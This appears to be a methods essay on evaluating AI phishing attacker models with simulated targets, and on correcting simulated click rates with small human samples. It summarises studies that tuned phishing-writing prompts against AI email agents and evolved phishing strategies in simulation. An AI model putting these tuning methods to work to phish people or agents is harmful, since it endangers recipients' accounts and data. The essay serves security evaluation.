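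The tester also has to repeat the check as attackers change. Across ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on how long patients lived without their disease worsening explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues attribute such declines to better treatments for patients whose disease has progressed, and warn that a surrogate may also fail for a drug that works in a new way. Similarly, personas that ranked every earlier attacker correctly may misrank an attacker model with a new tactic, such as building trust over a week before asking for anything.

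## Have rankings from simulated users held with real people?

No published phishing study has ranked the same attacker models with both simulated targets and people, so the nearest evidence comes from fields where researchers have ranked AI systems both ways. In those fields, simulated users have ranked helpful assistants fairly well when the assistants clearly differed in quality. The evidence on persuaders, who are closer to phishing attackers, is thinner and less encouraging. (The customer-service experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues don't bear on this question, because each team tested a single agent with people.)

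### Assistants that people want to succeed

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. In each conversation, the person worked with an assistant on a maths problem or a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants and rated them.

Some simulated users had only the task and its background. Others also had a profile with details such as how the person wrote, how often they asked for clarification, and what they knew or wanted. Dou and colleagues compared the human and simulated ratings of the nine assistants, and of 27 smaller groups, each covering one assistant at one difficulty level or with one type of document. The Spearman correlations follow, using the profile that did best across the 27 groups.

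| Items ranked | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 9 assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the 27 groups, where profiles improved the match on both tasks, but a tester who wants to rank attacker models needs the second row. In tutoring, the simulated order of the nine assistants was close to the human order even without profiles. The drop from 0.97 to 0.88 means little, because with nine assistants a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98.

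The correlations for documents may be low because the human ratings don't reliably rank seven of the nine assistants. People gave those seven average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. When two people worked on the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time.

With full profiles, the ordinary correlation for the same nine assistants was 0.93, far above the rank correlation of 0.37. One assistant, Phi-3 Medium, averaged only 5.92 with people, and a simulator that scores one very bad system much lower than the rest can get a high ordinary correlation without ranking the others correctly. A phishing test with one very weak attacker among several capable ones could produce a similarly misleading correlation.

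The profiles also had an advantage over personas that a tester writes before seeing the lures, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the human conversation that the simulation was meant to reproduce. If an assistant confused a student, the profile might describe someone who often asks for clarification, which would give the simulator a hint about the assistant.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using profiles that people had written two years earlier. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. One version had extra training on the participant's own preferences, another had extra training on many people's, a third received a description of the participant, and the fourth was the standard model. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment.

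The simulated participants ranked the four versions in the same order as people did, and the estimated strengths of the versions correlated at 0.98 with the estimates from the human data. When GPT-4o instead ranked the versions from the real participants' conversations, it swapped the top two. People's final choices showed no significant difference between those two, so the swap may not be a mistake.

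Agreement with individuals was much weaker. The average Kendall correlation between a simulated participant's ranking and the real participant's was 0.11 when GPT-4o held its own conversations and 0.22 when it read the human ones. Real participants' rankings correlated at 0.57 with their own ratings from the same session. This is direct evidence that simulated participants can rank systems correctly on average while poorly matching the individuals they simulate.

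A shared preference for longer replies may explain part of the success. People and simulated participants had this preference to about the same degree, and the two versions with extra training wrote longer replies. But the simulated participants who held their own conversations valued replies that tried to build a personal relationship less than people did. If two attackers differ mainly in how well they build rapport, personas might underrate the one who is better at it.

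The result is similar for search systems. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated user ranked 14 conversational search systems, and its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with NIST's. If there were no ties, the two rankings put about 82% of pairs in the same order. The rankings agreed where the systems clearly differed in quality, and the agreement came from the simulator's judgements of the answers' relevance. This agreement is therefore better evidence that a model can grade search results than that it behaves like a person searching.

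Using the same judge for real and simulated users can also inflate agreement. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) scores simulators by how well they reproduce a ranking of agents based on real users' reactions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels both the real and the simulated reactions, so if it consistently misreads reactions to one agent, both rankings will contain the same error. A phishing test can avoid this by having a program record the clicks.

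All of these users wanted help and knew they were dealing with a system they could judge, whereas a phishing recipient gains nothing from the sender's success and may not notice there is anything to judge. The results make it plausible that simulated targets can tell a competent attacker from an incompetent one, but they are weak evidence that simulated targets can rank several capable attackers who use different tactics.

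### Persuaders who did better with people than with a bot

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared persuaders on a scripted target and on people. Humans and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, each tried to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew nine facts about the proposals, such as whether one would speed up AI development. The target didn't know four of them. Learning two specific facts out of those four would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one, so the persuader had to work out which facts to reveal.

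The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in the "revealed" version of the game, but had to ask in the "hidden" version.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better for it. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them, and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal under those values. In the third, people acted on their own views. The table shows the share of games the persuader won.

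| Target | Hidden: humans | Hidden: o3 | Revealed: humans | Revealed: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

In the revealed version, o3 beat the human persuaders with every target. In the hidden version, the human persuaders clearly beat o3 when the target was the bot, but not when the targets were people. o3's leads of 17 and 6 points with human targets are not statistically significant, so the human data don't establish that o3 was the better persuader there. They do show that the human persuaders' advantage depended on the target. Between the first two rows, the gap moved by 40 points in o3's favour, with a standard error of about 11 points if the games are treated as independent.

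Moore and colleagues give several reasons for the change. People volunteered information about what they wanted, so o3 could succeed without asking for it. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, but a person might go along with the persuader. People may also have responded to rhetoric, or changed their minds about what mattered to them.

To test how much the targets' decisions mattered, the researchers used transcripts of the games with people to calculate what the bot would have chosen given the same facts. In the hidden version with assigned values, the bot would have accepted the proposal in only 2% of games for both human and o3 persuaders. Most of the successes with people therefore depended on something the bot ignored.

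The replay also shows that persuaders adapt to their targets. Human persuaders won 29% of hidden games when they faced the bot live, partly because they asked it an average of 6.1 questions per game, compared with 1.6 when the target was a person. Replaying conversations with people would have shown a tie between humans and o3, whereas a live contest with the bot showed a large human lead. This adaptation is also a problem for phishing tests that use live chats, but not for those that use finished emails.

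The results from people also have limits. The researchers started 413 games with assigned values but kept only 184, dropping 47 that were unfinished and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. This made the game fairer, but it may have removed the least attentive people, who are important in a phishing study. Persuasion in this game was also often harmless to the target, since some proposals were good for both players, whereas giving away a password is harmful.

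More recent evidence makes it more credible that AI persuades real people better than human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuaders shifted people's agreement with British policy positions by 8.2 points more, on a 0–100 scale, than randomly chosen members of the public did. They also beat laypeople selected for their persuasiveness by 5.6 points. The contest with the bot would have been misleading about how AI and human persuaders compare in conversations like these.

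A language-model persona is much less rigid than the bot, so the same persuaders won't necessarily do best against it. It may volunteer information even more readily than people do. But attackers could still score well against a simulated phishing target because of a skill, such as careful questioning, that they hardly need with real people.

### Simulators that disagree about the best persuader

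Moore also led a study of simulated targets, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). The team built a target around a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each combination of them. A change in one belief can change the others, so someone who becomes more convinced that short videos reduce attention span may also become more convinced that social media are making people stupid.

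The simulated target processes each message in three steps. First, a language model splits the message into claims and estimates which beliefs each claim affects, in which direction, and how much the claim relies on logic, emotion or authority. A program then adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, making a larger adjustment when the claim is relevant and uses the one style that this target responds to. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

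GPT-5.4 read each conversation, along with the target's reported belief after every turn, and rated how human the target seemed. On average, it gave the Bayesian target 81.3 out of 100, real people 80.0, and an ordinary language-model target 64.7. A second language-model target, whose instructions described the belief network but which didn't use the program to update it, scored 64.2.

These scores depend on one model's assumptions about how people behave. A more direct test compared the targets' beliefs after a conversation to the final beliefs of people who had started from similar positions. The Bayesian target's average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for both language-model targets and 0.151 when another person's answers were used as the prediction. The differences are tiny, and the test used only one topic, so Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

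Next, they had six persuaders argue with all three targets about 27 topics. Five were language models, from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic. The sixth, which they call the *naive policy*, repeated one sentence every turn, saying that the claim was true or false. The naive policy ranked second of six with the ordinary language-model target, first with the one that had the network description, and last with the Bayesian target.

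In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the ordinary target's belief from 2.7 to 3.0 on a 100-point scale. The repeated sentence moved it from 2.7 to 92. It's hard to imagine many people reacting like that.

The Bayesian target therefore probably ranks the naive policy correctly in last place. However, its design makes that result likely, because the program gives claims more weight when they use logic, emotion or authority, and a bare assertion uses little of any of them. Ranking this persuader correctly doesn't show that the target ranks the other five correctly.

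No human ranking of the six exists, because the only persuader in the human part of the study was GPT-5, which wasn't among them. The three simulators disagree, so they can't all have the right order, but the disagreement doesn't show which is closest to people, and all three could be wrong. Results from a sample of 32 people also give a reason to doubt the Bayesian target. Those who heard more appeals to authority changed their minds less, yet a third of the target's personality types respond only to authority. That could matter for phishing, where many lures imitate official messages.

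Agreement between simulators also doesn't show that a ranking will hold with real people. *EIBench* (2026) ranks models on how well they handle other people's emotions in conversation. Two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each gave its own model a higher score. Once the researchers removed those models, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by human judges. Two models that both simulators placed in the middle came first and second in the human ranking, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 dropped several places.

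Even a simulated ranking that picks the right persuader may be of little use if people hardly respond to any of them. Doudkin and colleagues tested persuasion strategies on 15,000 synthetic participants and then tried selected ones on people. The people's answers barely changed, so any differences between strategies would have been hard to detect. In phishing, the same could happen if all the attackers' human click rates are close to zero.

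### Attackers tuned on one target and tested on another

Comparing targets matters more when an attacker has learned from one of them. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested how well such learning transfers between models. Its targets are email agents, AI systems that manage a user's inbox. The agents respond as assistants and don't play human recipients, so the results concern the security of AI agents. The study had no human participants.

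Tan and colleagues used feedback from each of six agents to revise a set of instructions for writing phishing emails. This produced six versions of the attacker, each tuned to a different agent. They then tested every version on all six agents, using a susceptibility score:

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

D is the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. C is the share where it clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. F₁ measures how well the agent separates phishing from harmless mail. A higher J means a more vulnerable agent.

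Before tuning, all six agents handled every phishing email from public collections safely. Tuning raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus from 0.12 to 0.95 but hardly changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Much of Qwen's gain was specific to the version tuned to it, since its average across versions tuned to different agents was only 0.42.

The score depended more on which agent received the emails than on which agent the attacker had been tuned to. Average scores by recipient ranged from 0.04 for Sonnet to 0.43 for Kimi K2.5, and no version of the attacker worked well on all six agents. Most of the published rates are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that each combination used about 12 phishing emails. That many emails is enough to show that Kimi is more vulnerable than Sonnet, but not to rank attacker versions with similar scores.

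Tan and colleagues also wrote a general version based on what they had learned from all six agents, and tested it on nine others. It had the highest average score, but its lead over the version tuned to GPT-5.4 was not significant. Some tactics therefore transfer between models, but this result doesn't show whether they transfer to people.

The evolutionary simulation by Sato and colleagues is closer to a persona test, because its victim stands in for a person. But the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both played the victim and wrote the messages, which were social media posts, not emails. In every round, the program tried 15 strategies with three messages each, copied the best three, and combined or altered others to make the rest. Each extra point on the victim's ten-point scale made a strategy 40% more likely to be chosen for combining or altering.

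Sato and colleagues repeated the simulation with victims given more information about phishing. One had public advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in its instructions, and another had a list of 16 psychological techniques. Ratings still rose over the 30 rounds, but more slowly. In another run, the victim received updated advice every round based on the most successful messages. Its ratings fell sharply at first, then rose, fell again around round 17, and rose once more towards the end.

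An attacker's score can therefore depend on when the tester measures it and on what the simulated victim has learned by then. A fair comparison would freeze the victim and show it every attacker's messages. Each simulation evolved its own strategies, so the ratings from different victims can't show whether one strategy would keep its rank with all of them. The next step would be to send people harmless versions of early and late messages and see whether the late ones get more clicks.

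## Can a small human sample correct a large simulation?

A tester who has simulated 10,000 recipients but can test only 200 people can use the human results in two ways. The tester can change the prompt, the model or its training until the personas behave more like the people. Or the tester can leave the simulator alone, measure its error on those 200 people, and adjust the simulated click rate accordingly. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call improving the simulator a *heuristic* approach and adjusting its results *statistical calibration*. They argue that heuristic improvements are useful for exploring ideas, but that conclusions about people need calibration and explicit assumptions.

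### Why a realistic simulator isn't enough

Suppose a new prompt brings the personas' click rates on ten lures close to the human rates, and the tester then trusts the simulated rate for an eleventh lure. Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for trusting that eleventh rate, drawing on a 2025 framework by Ludwig and colleagues.

One condition is that the lures must not be in the model's training data. Phishing templates and published experiments are easy to find online, and a model trained on them may do better on those lures than on new ones. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so a tester usually can't check. The tester can avoid this problem by listing every lure of interest in advance and testing a random selection on people. Agreement between the model and people on the selection then estimates their agreement on the whole list, but not on lures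 outside it.

The other condition is that the simulator's errors must not distort the comparison the tester wants to make. If personas' click rates are 2 percentage points too high for formal emails and 2 points too low for chatty ones, the average error is zero, but the estimated gap between a formal attacker and a chatty one is wrong by 4 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet an analysis using those labels was biased by roughly 30% and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

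To confirm that the errors are harmless for new lures, the tester would need the human results that the simulation was supposed to replace.

Simulated targets can show differences that don't exist in people. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) used language models to simulate 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A tester comparing two equally good attackers on simulated targets could easily conclude that one is better.

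Improving the prompt is still worthwhile if it makes each persona better at predicting the person it represents, because the personas are then more useful for statistical correction.

### Correcting a click rate with 200 people

The best-known correction is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a small set of cases that have both a real result and a prediction with a large set that has only predictions. The average error in the small set, which they call the *rectifier*, corrects the average prediction in the large set:

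corrected rate = simulated rate in the large set + (human rate − simulated rate in the small set)

In an invented example, 10,200 employees fill in a questionnaire and the tester builds a persona for each. The tester then sends the calendar lure to 200 randomly chosen employees and to all the personas. Among the 10,000 personas whose employees didn't get the lure, 34% click. Among the 200 employees who did, 10% click, compared with 30% of their personas. The corrected estimate is 34 + (10 − 30) = 14%.

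Its standard error depends on how the clicks line up within the pairs:

| | Persona clicked | Persona didn't click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person clicked | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Person didn't click | 48 | 132 | 180 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Count a click as 1 and no click as 0, and subtract the person's result from the persona's. The difference is 1 in 48 pairs, −1 in eight and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 56/200 − 0.2² = 0.24. The standard error is then

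√(0.24/200 + 0.34 × 0.66/10,000) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 21%.

The correction removed the large bias in the simulated 34%, but the result is less precise than the human data alone. The 200 people give an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 2.1 points. Even if the personas of all 20 human clickers had clicked, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 2.9 points.

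The formula does badly here because it gives the personas too much weight. The 200 matched personas clicked 4 points less often than the other 10,000, which might mean that the tester happened to pick unusually cautious employees. The formula corrects for this by adding 4 points to the human rate of 10%. But a 4-point difference could easily be chance in a sample of 200, and these personas don't predict well which employees are cautious.

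Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate in the large set − simulated rate in the small set)

A λ of 1 gives the original correction, and a λ of 0 ignores the personas. If Y is the person's result, F is the persona's, n is the number of pairs and N is the number of extra personas, the most precise estimate comes from

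λ = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(F))

The covariance is the share of pairs in which both the person and the persona clicked, minus the share expected by chance, or 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The variance of the personas' results is about 0.224, so λ is 0.03/(1.02 × 0.224), or about 0.13. The new estimate is 10 + 0.13 × 4, or about 10.5%, and its standard error is 2.07 points, compared with 2.12 for the people alone. In large samples, the weighted estimate is always at least as precise as the estimate from the human data alone.

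For the correction to work, the 200 people must be a random sample of the population that the 10,000 personas represent, so the tester can't use volunteers or invented personas that don't describe particular people. The tester must also run both sets of personas with the same model, prompt and lure. If each person receives several lures, the calculation must account for the correlation between that person's responses.

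The tester also can't use the same human results both to tune the simulator and to correct it, as Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. A prompt chosen because it fits those 200 people will look more accurate on them than on everyone else, which makes the correction too small. Setting aside half of the people for tuning avoids the problem but wastes data. Zrnic and Candès (2023) offer a more efficient method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. The tester could split the 200 people into five groups of 40, tune the simulator on four groups, measure its error on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used to measure the error once.

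### How much do the personas add?

If the number of extra personas is very large, the variance of the weighted estimate is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, F)/Var(F). Substituting that value leaves

Var(Y) × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between a person's result and the persona's. The human data alone would give Var(Y)/n. With the personas, n people therefore count as n/(1 − r²) people.

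| Correlation between person and persona | 200 people count as | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 208 | 4% |
| 0.35 | 228 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 267 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 392 | 96% |

The simulated click rate doesn't appear in the formula. Personas that click far too often can be useful if the ones that click most represent the people most likely to click. Even personas that reliably do the opposite of the people they represent would help, because λ can be negative. Accurate averages add nothing on their own. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts roughly the average answer for everyone, which looks accurate but contributes almost nothing to a corrected estimate.

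The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.2 with the people they were modeled on, which would increase the effective size of a human sample by about 4%. Other studies have found somewhat larger gains. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues report gains of up to 14% on two social surveys. The correction also reduced the bias in their estimates to below 5%, so it was useful for anyone who would otherwise have used the simulation uncorrected.

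Predictions about things other than behaviour can reduce the human data needed by much more. When Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used computer vision to help show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images instead of 449. But a galaxy's shape is visible in its image, while a persona's profile may not include what makes a person click on a given day.

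People's inconsistency also limits the gain. In the workplace described earlier, where a fifth of the staff are much more likely to click than the rest, even perfect personas would reach an r² of only 0.11. The 200 people would then be as informative as 225, and better language models could not raise the gain on a single lure above about 12%.

### Spending a budget on people and personas

A *mixed-subjects design* plans for both human and simulated data from the start. The tester runs a small pilot with people and their personas, estimates how well the personas predict the people's responses, and then decides how many of each to include in the main study. Van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* treats simulated responses as auxiliary measurements, not as substitutes for people.

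*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a software guide, works through an example with invented data. The budget is $5,000, a human response costs $5, and a simulated one costs a cent. The best plan uses 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, with each simulated participant answering under both conditions. Its standard error is 0.0431, compared with 0.0595 for 1,000 people and no simulation. That is as good as almost doubling the number of people, but the gain depends on how well the invented predictions correlate with the human answers, which is about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. With a correlation of 0.2 and one simulated response per participant, the same $5,000 would give about the same precision as roughly 1,020 people without simulation.

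To compare two attackers, the tester corrects each attacker's simulated rate with data from people who received that attacker's lures. The corrections have to be separate if personas respond to the attackers' styles. In the earlier example of a chatty attacker A and a formal attacker B, the human rates were 13% for A and 10% for B, and the simulated rates were 26% and 30%. The simulated rates were therefore 16.5 points too high on average. Subtracting 16.5 points from both gives 9.5% for A and 13.5% for B, which still ranks B first. Subtracting 13 points from A's rate and 20 from B's ranks A first, as in the human data.

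Van Loon and Kanopka's software can also use a separate λ for each condition, in case personas predict people better for one attacker than for the other. Sending every persona lures from both attackers makes the comparison more precise still, because a persona that clicks readily tends to raise both rates and has less effect on the gap between them.

But separate corrections require human data for every attacker. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the simulator's bias would be "just as happy using human responses alone". For lures people have already received, a phishing tester probably would be. A tester could save much more by predicting human click rates for lures people haven't received, but that prediction requires a stronger assumption.

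### Curves for lures that people never received

The tester can fit a *recalibration curve*, which converts a lure's simulated click rate into an estimated human one, and apply it to new lures. The curve relies on new lures following the same relationship as the old ones, whereas the 200-person correction relies on random sampling from a known population.

A logistic curve keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. With s for the simulated rate and h for the human rate, it has the form

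ln(h/(1 − h)) = a + b × ln(s/(1 − s))

If a = −1.74 and b = 0.87, simulated rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% become human rates of about 5%, 11%, 20% and 37%. A few dozen lures may be enough to fit the curve because it has only two numbers to estimate, but the curve will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape. The formula also cannot be used when every persona clicks or none does, because the logarithm is then undefined.

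*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the human rate never falls as the simulated rate rises. Suppose four lures have simulated rates of 10%, 20%, 35% and 60%, and human rates of 4%, 9%, 7% and 16%. The human rate falls from the second lure to the third, so the method replaces both rates with their average (weighted if the lures had different numbers of recipients). The fitted rates are 4%, 8%, 8% and 16%. This method can follow any increasing curve, but it needs more lures than a logistic curve does and often gives different lures the same fitted rate.

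A single rising curve can't reverse the order of two lures, but using it to convert each lure's rate before averaging can correct a ranking of attackers that averaging has distorted. It can't correct a ranking in which attacker B's simulated rate is higher than attacker A's in every scenario, because B's converted rates will also be at least as high as A's. If people nevertheless click more on A's lures, the tester needs a separate curve for each attacker, or a term in the formula for some feature of the writing, such as formality.

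### Leaving out a whole attacker

A common way to test a curve is to hide some lures at random, fit the curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts responses to the hidden ones. This test is too easy when the aim is to predict responses to a new attacker's lures, because the fitting data still includes other lures by the attackers who wrote the hidden ones.

Suppose four attackers, A to D, each write ten lures, and every lure fools 10% of people. Simulated personas have a click rate of 20% on each lure by A, B and C but 40% on each of D's, perhaps because they find D's official style convincing. The tester fits a straight line through zero to predict human rates from simulated ones. If the tester leaves one of D's lures out of the fit, the line predicts a human rate of about 14.5% for that lure, an error of 4.5 points. If the tester leaves out all ten, the line halves every simulated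 rate and predicts 20% for D's lures, an error of 10 points, which is the error the tester would have made if D had been a new attacker.

Fitting a separate curve for each attacker makes the random test even more misleading. In this example, the curves would predict every hidden lure perfectly, but a new attacker would have no curve.

The tester should therefore leave out each attacker in turn, fit the curve to the others, and predict the missing attacker's overall rate and its place in the human ranking. If a new attacker will also write for new scenarios, the tester should leave out a scenario along with the attacker. Different versions of one model probably write alike, so it's safer to leave out all of them at once.

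With four attackers, this test produces only four errors, however many lures and people it includes. If a fifth attacker is no more unusual than those four, its error has about a one-in-five chance of being the largest yet. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 attackers. A new model may well be more unusual than its predecessors, since developers try to make each one better.

### When a correction expires

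A change of simulator is the easiest to deal with. If a provider updates the model behind the personas, the old correction no longer applies, but the 200 people's responses are still valid. The tester can run those people's personas again on the new model and calculate a new correction at almost no cost. This doesn't work if the new model was trained on those responses, for example because the tester published them.

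Results for a new attacker take more work to correct because its lures have not been tested on people. The tester must either rely on a curve fitted to earlier results or send some of the new lures to people. The curve is especially doubtful if the new attacker's simulated rates are higher than any used to fit it, because the human data don't show whether the curve keeps rising or levels off beyond that range.

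Changes in the population are harder to correct for, because the right adjustment depends on what has changed. Suppose the simulated rate of 34% came from a second company, while the 200 matched pairs came from the first. If the second company has more warehouse workers, the tester can give warehouse workers more weight in the correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that this works when people with the same profile behave the same way at both companies. The reweighting would fail if only one company had trained its staff to spot phishing.

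Alternatively, the tester can make the label-shift assumption described earlier, applied here to two companies instead of two attackers. In the matched pairs, personas clicked for 60% of the people who clicked (12 of 20) and for 26.7% of those who didn't (48 of 180). If those shares also hold in the second company, its human click rate is

(34 − 26.7) / (60 − 26.7) ≈ 22%

The simple correction gave 14% from the same data. The 22% is also very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of about 1% to 43%, because the 60% is based on only 20 people who clicked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues successfully used the same assumption to count plankton in 2014 images with a correction based on 2013 images, but they had more than 420,000 labelled images.

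Even within one company, a correction can become outdated as people's behavior changes. If training reduces the human click rate from 10% to 6% and the personas still click 30% of the time, the old correction of −20 points will still give an estimate of 10%. Only new human data can reveal the drop, and detecting it reliably takes about 720 people before the training and another 720 after it.
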